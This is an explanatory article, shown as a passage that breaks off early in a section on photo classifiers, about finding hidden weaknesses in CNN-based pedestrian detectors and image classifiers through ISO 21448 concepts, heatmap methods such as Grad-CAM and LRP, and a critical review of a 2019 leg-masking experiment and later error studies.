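# Finding unknown insufficiencies of CNN-based classifiers through testing and visualisation

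## What an unknown insufficiency is, and how to look inside a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that passes an image through successive layers of small filters to reach a decision about it, such as that an X-ray shows pneumonia or that a pedestrian is at a particular spot. During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters' values, often millions of them, until the network's answers match the labels on a large collection of example images. Engineers choose the examples and the training procedure, but not the visual properties the network comes to depend on, some of which may cause errors in use. An unknown insufficiency is a weakness that the developers have not identified and therefore have no requirement or dedicated test for. Developers can look for one in two broad ways, by running the trained network on inputs that are likely to reveal errors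 and by making its internal responses visible so that a person can inspect them.

Pedestrian detection shows how a good score can hide such a weakness. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians in a test set that the detector fails to find. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight published detectors on four sets of street images. None of the sets came with age labels, so a developer who used them as supplied could not compute a miss rate for children. For the study, two annotators marked the larger and clearly visible pedestrians as adult or child, which produced 20,115 age labels. The miss rate for children exceeded the rate for adults by 20.14% on average. The overall gaps for gender and skin tone were small, at 1.19% and 0.44%.

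A gap like that is easy to miss in an average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 pedestrians are children and that a detector misses 10% of adults and 30% of children. Its overall miss rate is 11%, one point higher than if it missed children only as often as adults, and a developer whose limit was 12% would accept it. Some of the real gap probably comes from size, since children are shorter and fill fewer pixels. The annotators left out anyone under 50 pixels tall, which limits that effect but doesn't remove it.

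A careful engineer might have listed "child" as a category, but other weak spots are harder to anticipate. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) breaks down miss rates by body pose. The detectors missed people standing with their legs aligned more often than people in other stances, by 6.8 percentage points on average. They also missed people in side view more often than people facing towards or away from the camera. These effects are modest, but a requirements document is unlikely to have an entry for people whose legs are together, and such people are often waiting at a crossing.

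Whole vehicles can also pass a test but fail when conditions change slightly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars, dresses the dummies in its standard pedestrian test in black shirts and blue trousers. A Honda CR-V had earned the second-best rating, "advanced", in the night version of this test. In trials described in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers put reflective strips on the dummy's limbs, similar to those on a road worker's outfit, and neither the CR-V nor a Mazda CX-5 slowed down. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The trials show that a fixed test outfit can hide failures, but they do not prove a weakness in a CNN, because they covered complete braking systems, including sensors, and IIHS does not know why the Honda and the Mazda failed.

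### From weakness to wrong output

The car industry's vocabulary for this comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It is a companion to the older ISO 26262, which deals with failures such as a broken chip or a programming fault. ISO 21448 deals with systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, because what the engineers specified or built was not good enough for the situation. The 2022 edition is still in force, although BSI, the British standards body, lists its identical text, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as under review.

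ISO recognises two kinds of *functional insufficiency*. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some circumstance, called the *triggering condition*, activates it. A performance insufficiency is a "limitation of the technical capability" with the same effect. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the plainer terms incomplete requirements and technical limitations. If the weakness belongs to one element of the vehicle, such as a detection network, it first causes an *output insufficiency*, a wrong or missing output from that element. This may then lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, either alone or together with other elements' wrong outputs. ISO also notes that either kind of insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

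*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that must recognise signs ordering the driver to stop, but whose training images included nothing like one particular design of such a sign.

1. The gap in the training images is what they call a *safety concern*, a source of insufficiencies. This link is their addition to ISO's chain.
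2. The functional insufficiency is the trained network's inability to generalise to that design.
3. The triggering condition is the appearance of such a sign on the road.
4. The output insufficiency is that the network does not recognise it correctly.
5. The hazardous behaviour is that the car drives on.

The chain can break before it reaches hazardous behaviour. If the network mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops. ISO therefore calls a weakness a *potential* functional insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour. The detectors' weakness on children is thus a potential insufficiency until someone connects it to a vehicle that fails to brake. The first four links also apply to photo and X-ray classifiers, but the last one, the behaviour of a vehicle, needs a counterpart such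 as a wrong diagnosis.

It is not always clear whether a weakness lies in the specification or in the performance. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car passing a row of parked vehicles, where the system cannot predict the behaviour of a hidden pedestrian. This could be called a technical limit, but the paper also traces it to the specification, which did not mention occluded areas that might contain people, so part of the remedy is to add them. The distinction is even less clear for a trained network, because the same images both define the task and produce the network's performance.

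### Known, unknown, hazardous, harmless

ISO 21448 also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight and the car brakes, as in the tests | Low sun dazzles the camera, and the engineers have recorded it |
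| **Unknown** | Someone crosses in a carnival costume that nobody tested, and the car brakes | Someone crosses in clothing that nobody tested, and the car does not brake |

The lower right-hand cell matters most here. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) summarises the standard's aim as making that cell as small as possible. Engineers can evaluate the risk from known hazardous scenarios one by one. For unknown ones, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they need statistical evidence from testing that the remaining risk is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, so a single common scenario can contribute more risk than a thousand rare ones.

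The scheme has gaps. ISO suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* points out, none for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adds that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", the term on which the whole division depends. An insufficiency can also be unknown when the scenario is known. A team may have "child crosses the road" on its list of scenarios and still be unaware that its detector is weak on children. Finding that insufficiency requires examining the network or its errors, and a longer list of scenarios may not help.

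### Why no specification lists every weakness

In ordinary software, identifiable lines of code implement a requirement, so a tester can check the code against it. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, notes that a trained network lacks this traceability. No line of the program deals with children or stop signs. Instead, developers supply labelled examples, and the training procedure looks for a function that reproduces the labels, so the training data stand in for the specification. ISO accepts this in an annex that Gauerhof quotes. According to the annex, engineers use machine learning mainly where "a full specification of the problem at hand is not possible", and its example is pedestrians, because nobody could describe every way they might appear.

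Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a single intersection. An engineer can list its lanes, signs and traffic lights, then add weather and illumination, then the colour and texture of every object. The combinations become practically endless long before the list reaches the level of pixels, which are the CNN's input. The written description therefore stays coarse, and the people who collect the data have to hope that recording in many real places will capture the details nobody specified. New kinds of objects also appear over time. When electric scooters arrived, many detection datasets had no examples of them, and a detector would generally have classified their riders as pedestrians.

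Better data would reduce this problem but not remove it, because many different functions fit the same images equally well, and training settles on one of them for reasons that have little to do with safety. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Abrecht and colleagues observe that two networks can reach the same performance and yet have completely different insufficiencies, none of them obvious. For example, two detectors might each miss 50 of 1,000 test pedestrians, but one misses mostly people in dark coats at dusk and the other mostly people in wheelchairs. Their scores are identical, so a developer who chooses between them by score alone does not know which pedestrians the chosen detector is more likely to miss.

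Insufficiencies can also affect common cases. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with bent ones, even though straight elbows were three times as common in the images. An engineer who looked for weak spots only among the rarest poses would not have found this one.

Average scores add to the problem because they count every error alike. A missed pedestrian 80 metres away counts as much as one directly in front of the car, and a test set full of large, unobstructed people produces a misleadingly high score. Gauerhof concludes that the network with the best average may still not be good enough, while one with a lower average may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. Dividing the test set into groups helps, as it did with the children, but someone must first think of which groups to check.

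Some order among the possible weaknesses therefore helps a search. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, divided the insufficiencies of deep neural networks (DNNs, the wider family to which CNNs belong) into five:

- Lack of generalisation: accuracy drops when the input differs from the training data, for instance when a network trained on European cities meets an Asian one.
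- Lack of robustness: disturbances in the input, such as dust or a squashed insect on the lens, spoil the output. So do adversarial patterns, changes that an attacker designs to cause an error and that people hardly notice.
- Lack of explainability: nobody can state exactly which features of the input were relevant to the result, or which rules led to it.
- Lack of plausibility: the output is physically impossible, such as a pedestrian where none could stand, or comes with more confidence than it deserves.
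- Lack of efficiency: the network needs more time, memory or computation than the vehicle can spare.

The three researchers claim that their list is comprehensive, but its items are of different kinds. An unfamiliar city can trigger a failure to generalise, but it is less clear what would trigger a lack of explainability. Abrecht and colleagues instead classify incomprehensibility as a source of insufficiencies, because it limits what anyone can find out about the network and reduces evaluation mostly to statistical tests of a black box. That seems the better classification. Visualisation is an attempt to reduce this limit, and understanding it requires knowing what happens in the network between the image and the answer.

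### How a CNN gets from pixels to a score

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A colour image is three such grids. A *filter* is a much smaller grid of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it, and records the sum of the products. It then moves the filter one step along and repeats.

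Suppose a filter has two rows, [−1, 1; −1, 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. Its weighted sum is 2 over a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, [0, 1; 0, 1], 0 over an evenly bright patch, [1, 1; 1, 1], and −2 over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the −2 becomes 0. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, but not to the reverse.

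Each resulting number is an *activation*. The grid of activations that one filter produces across the image is its *feature map*, and a high value at some position means that the filter's pattern occurs there. A layer has many filters, often hundreds, and each produces a feature map. The next layer takes these maps as input, and its filters combine edges into corners and textures. Later layers respond to larger arrangements, perhaps a wheel or a face, though a filter may not match anything we have a name for. The network usually also shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest of every four neighbouring values. The last maps are coarse, and each of their cells depends on a large part of the image.

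Finally, the network combines the last feature maps into one number per class, the *class score*, and picks the class with the highest score. A detector does this for many candidate boxes in the image and reports a pedestrian wherever the pedestrian score passes a threshold. A formula called softmax commonly turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the answer is correct, because softmax divides the full 100% among the listed classes even when the object belongs to none of them.

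During training, the algorithm compares the scores with the correct label, works backwards through the network to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each computed value is a *gradient*, the rate at which one number changes when another does. Gradients are also useful for inspecting the network.

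### Four ways to make the inside visible

An *activation map* shows what in an image caused a single feature map to respond. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus popularised the technique in 2014. They took one strong activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, layer by layer, down to the pixels. The result is a picture of the pattern that activated the filter. Repeating this for the images to which a filter responds most strongly gives a fair idea of what it detects, such as a dog's snout or a line of text in the corner of the photo. An activation map does not show how much the filter contributes to a particular classification.

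The other three methods start from the network's score for one class on one image. Each produces a *heatmap*, a picture that marks how much each region of the image contributed to that score, according to the method.

*Gradient saliency*, which Karen Simonyan and colleagues described in 2013, is the simplest. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and displays its absolute value, so a pixel is bright if a tiny change to it would change the score a lot. This measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose a unit adds two inputs but its output is capped at 1, and both inputs are 1. Reducing either input slightly leaves the output unchanged, so both gradients are zero, even though the two inputs together produce the entire output. Saliency maps also tend to be speckled and hard to read.

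*Grad-CAM*, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, gives up fine detail for legibility. (Despite the name, its product is a heatmap for a class, not an activation map of one filter.) Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It usually works on the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps are coarse but come closest to whole objects. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map in that layer, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the map, and $y$ for the class score. Then

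$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient over the map and measures how strongly the class score depends on that filter's pattern. The heatmap $L$ is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values in the sum set to zero.

A small example has two feature maps of four cells each. The first is [1, 0; 0, 0], so its pattern occurs only in the top left. If the gradients in its four cells are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, its weight is their average, 0.5. The second map is [0, 0; 0, 2], with a strong response in the bottom right, and its weight is 1. Multiplying each map by its weight gives [0.5, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 2], which add up to [0.5, 0; 0, 2]. ReLU changes nothing because no value is negative. When this result is stretched over the image, the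 heatmap is strongest in the bottom right and a quarter as strong in the top left.

If the second map in the example had a weight of −1, the bottom right cell would be −2 and ReLU would set it to zero, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against a class. Software also usually rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, so [0.5, 0; 0, 2] and [0.05, 0; 0, 0.2] look the same on screen, although the second is a tenth as strong. Resolution is limited too, because a common type of network reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to final maps of 7 by 7, where each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. A pedestrian 50 pixels tall, the smallest that Li and colleagues counted, is about one and a half blocks high, so such a heatmap cannot separate the head from the legs.

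*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), from Sebastian Bach and colleagues in 2015, goes all the way back to the pixels without relying on sensitivity. It treats the class score as a quantity to divide up, called relevance, and hands it down from each layer to the one before. In the basic rule, a unit $j$ in the earlier layer receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k$$

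Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $k$ in the later layer, $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$, and the sum over $i$ covers all units that feed into $k$. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score, apart from small corrections such as a constant that keeps the denominator away from zero.

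Suppose a unit has two inputs, one with activation 4 and weight 0.5, the other with activation 1 and weight 1. They contribute 2 and 1, so the unit's value is 3. LRP divides a relevance of 3 in proportion to these contributions, giving 2 to the first input and 1 to the second. The gradients are the weights, 0.5 and 1, which rank the inputs in the opposite order. The gradient measures how the unit's value would respond to a small change in an input, while LRP divides the current value among the inputs, so two heatmaps of the same decision can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

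All three heatmap methods need a score to start from. This makes them awkward to apply to missed pedestrians, the error that matters most in driving, because the detector outputs no box to explain. The investigator has to pick the candidate box where the person stands and ask what contributed to its below-threshold score.

### What a heatmap leaves to the viewer

Sämann and colleagues describe how safety engineers hope to use heatmaps. An expert looks through heatmaps of a pedestrian detector and notices that only certain parts of the body are relevant to its decisions. The detector may score well on people in full view, but the expert can now predict that it will miss someone when a parked car hides those parts. The expert can make this prediction without first testing the detector on occluded pedestrians, and then knows which test would confirm it.

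The expert did the decisive part of that work, because a heatmap doesn't show whether the marked region is a legitimate reason for the answer. The bright bottom right cell in the Grad-CAM example might cover a pedestrian's legs, which would be reassuring, or it might cover the white stripes of a zebra crossing beside the pedestrian. People and crossings appear together in many training images, so the stripes may have become a spurious feature, an image property that occurs with the right answer but has no proper bearing on it. The heatmap is [0.5, 0; 0, 2] in both cases. Only somebody who knows what a pedestrian is, and that people also cross where there are no stripes, can tell the two cases apart.

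The marked region often does not show which feature the network used, because one cell may cover both legs and stripes, and the heatmap does not separate shape from colour or texture. The method may also mark the wrong region. A heatmap is best treated as a source of hypotheses, which can be tested by changing the image, for example by painting out the stripes but leaving the person, and running the network again.

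## A pedestrian detector with half the body masked

In 2019, researchers at the car supplier Bosch and the University of York tested a pedestrian detector by covering the lower half of the people in street photographs and recording how the network's feature maps changed. The experiment grew out of a longer effort to write a safety case for such a detector, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. An early paper from that effort, *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (2017) by Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof and Christian Heinzemann, suggested using saliency maps to check whether a network's answers are plausible and to explain failed tests.

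A plausibility check for a pedestrian detector could involve confirming that, in correct detections, the map marks the person rather than the kerb. It would still be unclear which claim in a safety case such a map would support.

### Three sources of insufficiency

In *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018) examine this question for a CNN that detects pedestrians in camera images. If the CNN fails, the car may brake when no pedestrian is there, brake too late, or not brake at all. Their requirements use letters in place of the numbers a real project would set. The CNN must detect pedestrians of a given height and width in pixels, even when Y% of the body is hidden, and must produce fewer than W2 misses per 1,000 frames. They then identify three sources of functional insufficiencies in such a detector.

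They use *underspecification* to mean that the intended function is more varied than the specification, which is not the machine-learning sense of the word. For instance, a specification might cover only people who walk or stand, although the developers also want the car to brake for someone lying on the road. The proposed countermeasures include a hazard analysis that covers conditions such as low sun, fog and reflective surfaces, an explicit list of excluded uses, and checks during operation that the assumptions about the surroundings still hold.

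The *semantic gap* arises when developers rely on knowledge that they have neither written down nor justified. For a trained network, this knowledge is mostly about the data. Everyone on a team may feel sure what a pedestrian is, so nobody records whether the word includes a child in a pushchair, or how closely a box has to fit the body. The team then has little basis for claiming that its test images are relevant to the task. The main remedy is to write descriptions of the pedestrian variants and tolerances for their location.

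The *deductive gap* arises when developers make an invalid assumption while moving from one level of the design to the next. Even if the specification is complete and clear, the network may learn the wrong features. For example, a team might assume that a detector will recognise half-hidden people because its training set includes some.

The three sources depend on each other, as in the paper's example of a firefighter. If the specification doesn't mention firefighters, the people who collect the images have no reason to look for any, so the data set may not contain them. The network then gets no training on people in helmets and heavy protective coats and may fail to recognise them. The error shows up in the trained network, but it began as underspecification. A test set based on the same specification would not reveal the error, because it would lack firefighters too.

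Gauerhof, Munk and Burton call for visualisation only to address the deductive gap. They set out nine goals for that gap and use feature visualisation as evidence for two of them: that the developers sufficiently understand what influences the network, and that the features it has learnt are sufficient for its function. The method they describe is the activation map of Zeiler and Fergus. Restricting visualisation to this gap makes sense because an activation map computed from pictures without firefighters cannot show how the network responds to a firefighter, although a map that reveals a dependence on, say, the outline of a bare head might prompt an engineer to think of helmets.

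All of this was a plan in 2018. The paper lists the evidence a safety case would need but collects none of it, and it states that the methods' effectiveness still needed detailed evaluation.

### The masking experiment

The experiment examined the requirement about partly hidden pedestrians, which specifies how much of the body may be out of sight but not which part. On a real street, a parked car or a pushchair hides the legs, while an umbrella hides the head. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, note that developers would typically check such a requirement by including some partly hidden people in the test images and counting how many the detector finds. They wanted to know what such a test can miss, as part of a formal argument about how much confidence to place in test results.

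They trained a SqueezeNet, a CNN designed to work with few weights, on CityPersons, a collection of street photographs with boxes drawn around the pedestrians. They inspected activation maps to find feature maps that responded to the lower part of the body. Then they masked the lower 50% of every pedestrian the network had detected and compared the response of the selected feature maps with and without the mask. They made this comparison on the 383 Munich images in the test data.

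The comparison needs a rule for when a feature map counts as active on the lower body. Burton and colleagues compare two averages. Write $m_p$ for the value of the activation map at pixel $p$, $L$ for the set of pixels in the lower part of the pedestrian's box, $n_L$ for their number, and $n$ for the number of pixels in the whole map. The feature map counts as active if

$$\frac{1}{n_L}\sum_{p \in L} m_p \;>\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} m_p$$

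In words, the lower part of the box must be brighter on average than the activation map as a whole.

In an invented activation map of 16 cells, the lower part of the box covers four. If these four cells have the values 6, 4, 5 and 5 and the other twelve have the value 1, the lower part averages 5 and the whole map averages 32/16 = 2. Since 5 is more than 2, the feature map counts as active. When the mask covers the legs, the four values drop to 0, 1, 1 and 0. The lower part then averages 0.5 and the whole map averages 14/16, or about 0.88, so the feature map no longer counts as active.

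The rule only classifies a feature map as active or inactive. If the four cells had dropped to 1.1 each, the whole feature map would average about 1.03 and still count as active, although most of its response had gone. The reported percentages are therefore shares of cases that passed the rule and do not measure how strong the response was.

The published table has ten rows, one for each selected channel, which is another word for a feature map's place in its layer. Without the mask, the channels were active in 80.29% to 85.3% of cases. With it, they were active in 5% to 25%. Two of the rows read as follows:

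| Layer | Channel | Active, lower body visible | Active, lower body masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fire6/expand3x3 | 72 | 84.63% | 5.0% |
| fire6/concat | 264 | 84.63% | 25.0% |

Burton and colleagues conclude that these feature maps are particularly sensitive to the visibility of the lower body. They suggest extending the analysis to other feature maps to find more weaknesses, and retraining some layers or the whole network as a possible countermeasure.

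### Problems with the percentages

The two rows above describe the same feature map, so the ten rows contain fewer than ten separate findings. SqueezeNet consists of modules called fire2, fire3 and so on. Each module computes one set of feature maps with filters one pixel wide and another with filters three pixels wide, and a step called "concat" then stacks the two sets unchanged. In the published SqueezeNet design, each set in fire6 has 192 maps, so map 72 of the second set becomes map 192 + 72 = 264 of the stack. Both percentages should therefore match across the two rows. The unmasked percentages agree to the second decimal, but the masked percentages are 5% and 25%.

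Another pair of rows in the table, from fire7, is related in the same way. Both rows give 80.29% without the mask, but with it one gives 19.67% and the other 17.67%, so either the procedure varied between rows or some of the masked figures are wrong. A third pair consists of a map from fire5 and a shrunken copy of it, which leaves seven distinct filters in the table.

Burton and colleagues give the number of images but also do not say whether the percentages are of images, pedestrians or something else. All the masked percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 600 (5% would be 30 cases, 14.67% would be 88 and 20.5% would be 123), but most are impossible with a total of 383. None of the unmasked percentages fits a total of 600. The two columns therefore probably describe different sets of cases, although the comparison ought to use the same pedestrians with and without the mask.

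These irregularities are unlikely to have produced the overall result, since every channel fell from above 80% to 25% or less. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because the researchers had selected the channels for their response to the lower body. A network of this kind probably has close to 3,000 feature maps, since Gauerhof and colleagues read out 2,966 values, one per map, from a later SqueezeNet detector. A search through that many maps will find some that are bright where the legs are, so the high percentages in the unmasked column mostly confirm that the search worked.

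The masked column has limited value as evidence because there is good reason to expect a fall from almost any filter. The mask removes everything in the lower half of the box, including trouser edges, folds in the cloth and part of the pavement behind. A filter that responds to any vertical edge, whether on a leg, a lamppost or a door frame, would lose its response there too. The rule also compares the lower body with the whole picture, much of which may be empty road or sky, so many unspecialised filters might pass it when the legs are visible and fail it when they are masked.

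Controls could have separated these possibilities, but Burton and colleagues report none. They could have covered the upper half of each pedestrian and checked that the selected maps still responded to the legs. They could also have run the same comparison on randomly chosen maps. If those had also fallen from 80% to 20%, the result would be little evidence that the selected maps respond to legs in particular.

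A mask also puts a straight-edged patch across the middle of a person. The training images are unlikely to have included such patches, so the mask may affect the network in ways unrelated to the missing legs. The same group, Gauerhof and colleagues, found in 2020 that such an effect can be very large. They pasted boxes at random positions, not necessarily over pedestrians, into test images for another SqueezeNet-based detector, which they had trained on JAAD, a collection of short videos filmed from cars.

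The measure was the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over detection thresholds ranging from strict, with few false alarms, to lenient, with many. Plain grey boxes raised it from 29.03% to 35.49%. Boxes filled with random noise raised it to 97.95%, so the detector missed nearly everyone, including people elsewhere in the image. A box's fill can evidently affect detection more than the content it hides. In the 2019 experiment, the mask itself may likewise have caused some of the change in the feature maps.

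### From leg-sensitive maps to missed pedestrians

Even if the seven filters do respond to legs, this is not in itself a defect. Legs are part of a pedestrian, unlike the stripes of a zebra crossing, and a good detector probably needs filters for them. But Burton and colleagues list an "undue focus on lower body when detecting pedestrians" as an example in their table of what ordinary test data can fail to reveal. That is a much stronger claim, because it means the network's decisions depend on the lower body more than they should, and the experiment did not measure decisions. The paper does not report whether the mask changed the number of missed pedestrians. It also does not report a search for filters that respond to heads or shoulders, which might be just as numerous.

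In the submitted version of the paper, Burton and colleagues wrote that the result shows the network "is sensitive to particular body parts". The accepted version drops that sentence but keeps the phrase about undue focus. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either, that some feature maps respond where the legs are and stop responding there when a mask covers the legs.

The choice of pedestrians limits the result further. The test masked only people the network had already detected, so it left out those the network missed in the original photographs, the cases a safety engineer most wants to understand. Some of the boxes did not contain people; one detection in the paper's example picture is a road sign.

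The group did publish miss rates for hidden pedestrians a year later, for the detector trained on JAAD, in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020). Among people between 100 and 200 pixels tall, the log-average miss rate was 7.96% for those in full view, 16.14% for those with 25% to 75% of the body hidden, and 25.72% for those with more than 75% hidden. Among the smallest people, 50 to 75 pixels tall, the rate rose from 46.78% to 62.18%. Hiding the body makes detection harder, but the paper does not break the figures down by which part was hidden, so we cannot tell from them whether legs matter more than heads.

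A fairly simple experiment could supply the missing evidence. Testers would take 1,000 pedestrians that the detector finds in the original images, cover a different region in each run, and count how many the detector then misses. The invented numbers below show three patterns that would lead to different conclusions.

| Region covered | Dependence on the lower body | General weakness with hidden people | Reaction to the mask itself |
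| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower half of the person | 400 missed | 400 missed | 400 missed |
| Upper half of the person | 100 missed | 390 missed | 390 missed |
| Patch of equal size beside the person | 20 missed | 20 missed | 380 missed |

All three patterns have the same first row, so an experiment that masks only the lower half could not distinguish them. Only the first pattern would justify saying that the detector focuses too much on the lower body. Because masks are unnatural, the researchers would then have to look for the same difference in ordinary photographs by comparing people behind parked cars with people whose heads are hidden by umbrellas or signs.

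Another experiment would be needed to connect the misses to the seven filters. The researchers could leave the photographs unchanged, set the seven feature maps to zero and count the misses again. If the detector missed few additional pedestrians, or no more than after zeroing seven random maps from the same layers, it would not be relying on those filters, even if they respond clearly to legs.

Burton and colleagues are right that an overall test score would not reveal a dependence on legs. But testers could find it with an ordinary test, without looking inside the network, if they grouped the test images by which part of the body is hidden. The activation maps are useful for suggesting that grouping.

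More recent results make the suggestion look worth following up. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found weaker detection of pedestrians whose legs were aligned, as one would expect if the outline of separate legs helps detection. But it tested other networks and didn't hide the legs, so the finding doesn't confirm the 2019 claim.

### Ten kinds of error in eight videos

The group's next study, *Considering Reliability of Deep Learning Function to Boost Data Suitability and Anomaly Detection* (Gauerhof, Hagiwara, Schorn and Trapp, 2020), started from the errors the JAAD-trained detector made on eight test videos. The weather varied, and each video showed either an open plaza with a car park and a shopping centre or a street with shops and sculptures.

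They chose videos because a scene can change only so much from one frame to the next, so an error that persists over many frames probably has a cause in the scene rather than being a chance effect of small disturbances. Persistent errors also matter more for safety. The group's safety requirements allowed the detector to miss a person in at most one frame in five, on the assumption that the next component in the vehicle would ignore a change lasting a single frame.

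The procedure had two steps. First, the researchers marked each frame as correct if the detector found every pedestrian and reported no others, and as wrong otherwise. This step is easy to automate. Then they went through the wrong stretches by eye and looked for what the errors had in common, a job that later methods do automatically. They arrived at ten categories, which fall into three broader kinds:

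| Kind of error | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Missed pedestrian | partly hidden; fully visible; camouflaged against the background |
| False alarm | statue; tree or branches; signpost, lamppost, traffic light or barrier pole; "random objects"; second box on the same pedestrian |
| Disagreement with the labels | pedestrian without a label; predicted box shifted from the labelled one |

One video contained most of the errors at the plaza. After inspecting it, the researchers attributed most of its errors to two people who hardly stood out from their surroundings, one at the entrance to the shopping centre and the other close to the car. A breakdown by weather would have suggested snow as the cause, because the video was filmed on a snowy day. The worst video from the street had a long run of frames with errors, largely because the detector reported a row of statues as pedestrians. The detector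 also repeatedly missed a partly hidden person at the side of the picture and many people far away on the pavement. The researchers considered the distant misses less serious, because a car would not normally drive there, and the detector found the pedestrian who was crossing the road.

When the predicted box was shifted from the labelled one, the prediction usually fitted the person better. In those cases the error was in the test oracle, the reference used to decide whether an output is correct, which here was the set of boxes human annotators had drawn. An automatic score would still have counted some of these cases as detector errors.

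Some of the categories explain more than others. "Camouflaged" gives a possible cause, low contrast with the background, which the researchers could have tested by raising the contrast and running the detector again. "Fully visible" means only that the detector missed someone for no apparent reason, and "random objects" is similar. The analysis did not identify the weakness behind these errors. Dividing the category of partly hidden people by body part might have shown whether the detector depends on legs, but the study did not do this. The list is also unlikely to be complete, because the study covered only eight videos and one detector.

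Most of the proposed remedies involve adding training data. If the detector mistakes trees and lampposts for people, the developers should add images of trees and lampposts, and do the same for the kinds of pedestrian it misses. Better labelling should remove the disagreements and perhaps the double boxes. Rare and dangerous situations should appear more often in the training data than they do on the road. The developers would then retrain the detector, repeat the analysis and continue until the result is acceptable. The four researchers did not report carrying out this cycle, so it is not known how many statues the detector would still have mistaken for people after training on more images of them.

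They did test a second remedy, for inputs nobody had anticipated. FACER, short for feature activation consistency checker, is a small network that runs alongside the detector. It takes the sum of each of the detector's feature maps, the 2,966 values mentioned above, and classifies the image as normal or anomalous. The researchers trained it on images altered in six ways, for example with blur, noise or changed brightness. They scored it by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen anomalous image as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FACER scored 1.00 on test images with grey boxes and 0.90 on street photographs from another collection, Cityscapes. It did less well on changed brightness when it had not been trained on that alteration, probably because the brightness of the original videos already varied a lot.

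These scores measure how well FACER recognises unusual images, not how well it predicts the detector's mistakes. A Cityscapes photograph counts as an anomaly even if the detector finds every pedestrian in it. The researchers did not test FACER on the ten error categories, and it may not flag a statue or a badly lit pedestrian in an otherwise familiar street as anomalous. The only remedy they offered for such errors was the additional training data, and they had not measured its effect.

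## Photo classifiers that relied on borders and captions

The search through the eight driving videos started from frames that the detector got wrong, so it could not find a weakness that leads to correct answers on the available images. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, found such a weakness in a program that recognised horses in photographs largely by a copyright caption in the bottom left corner. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but had learned to read the questioner's face. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans could not answer when he could not see the face.

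Bach and colleagues found the caption by looking at heatmaps. Four years later, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues automated part of that work in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). Their method found a second fault that people looking through the heatmaps had missed.

### Which model had which fault

Both papers compare a CNN with another kind of classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 classes. The other classifier was the one that relied on the horse caption, although later accounts often blame a CNN.

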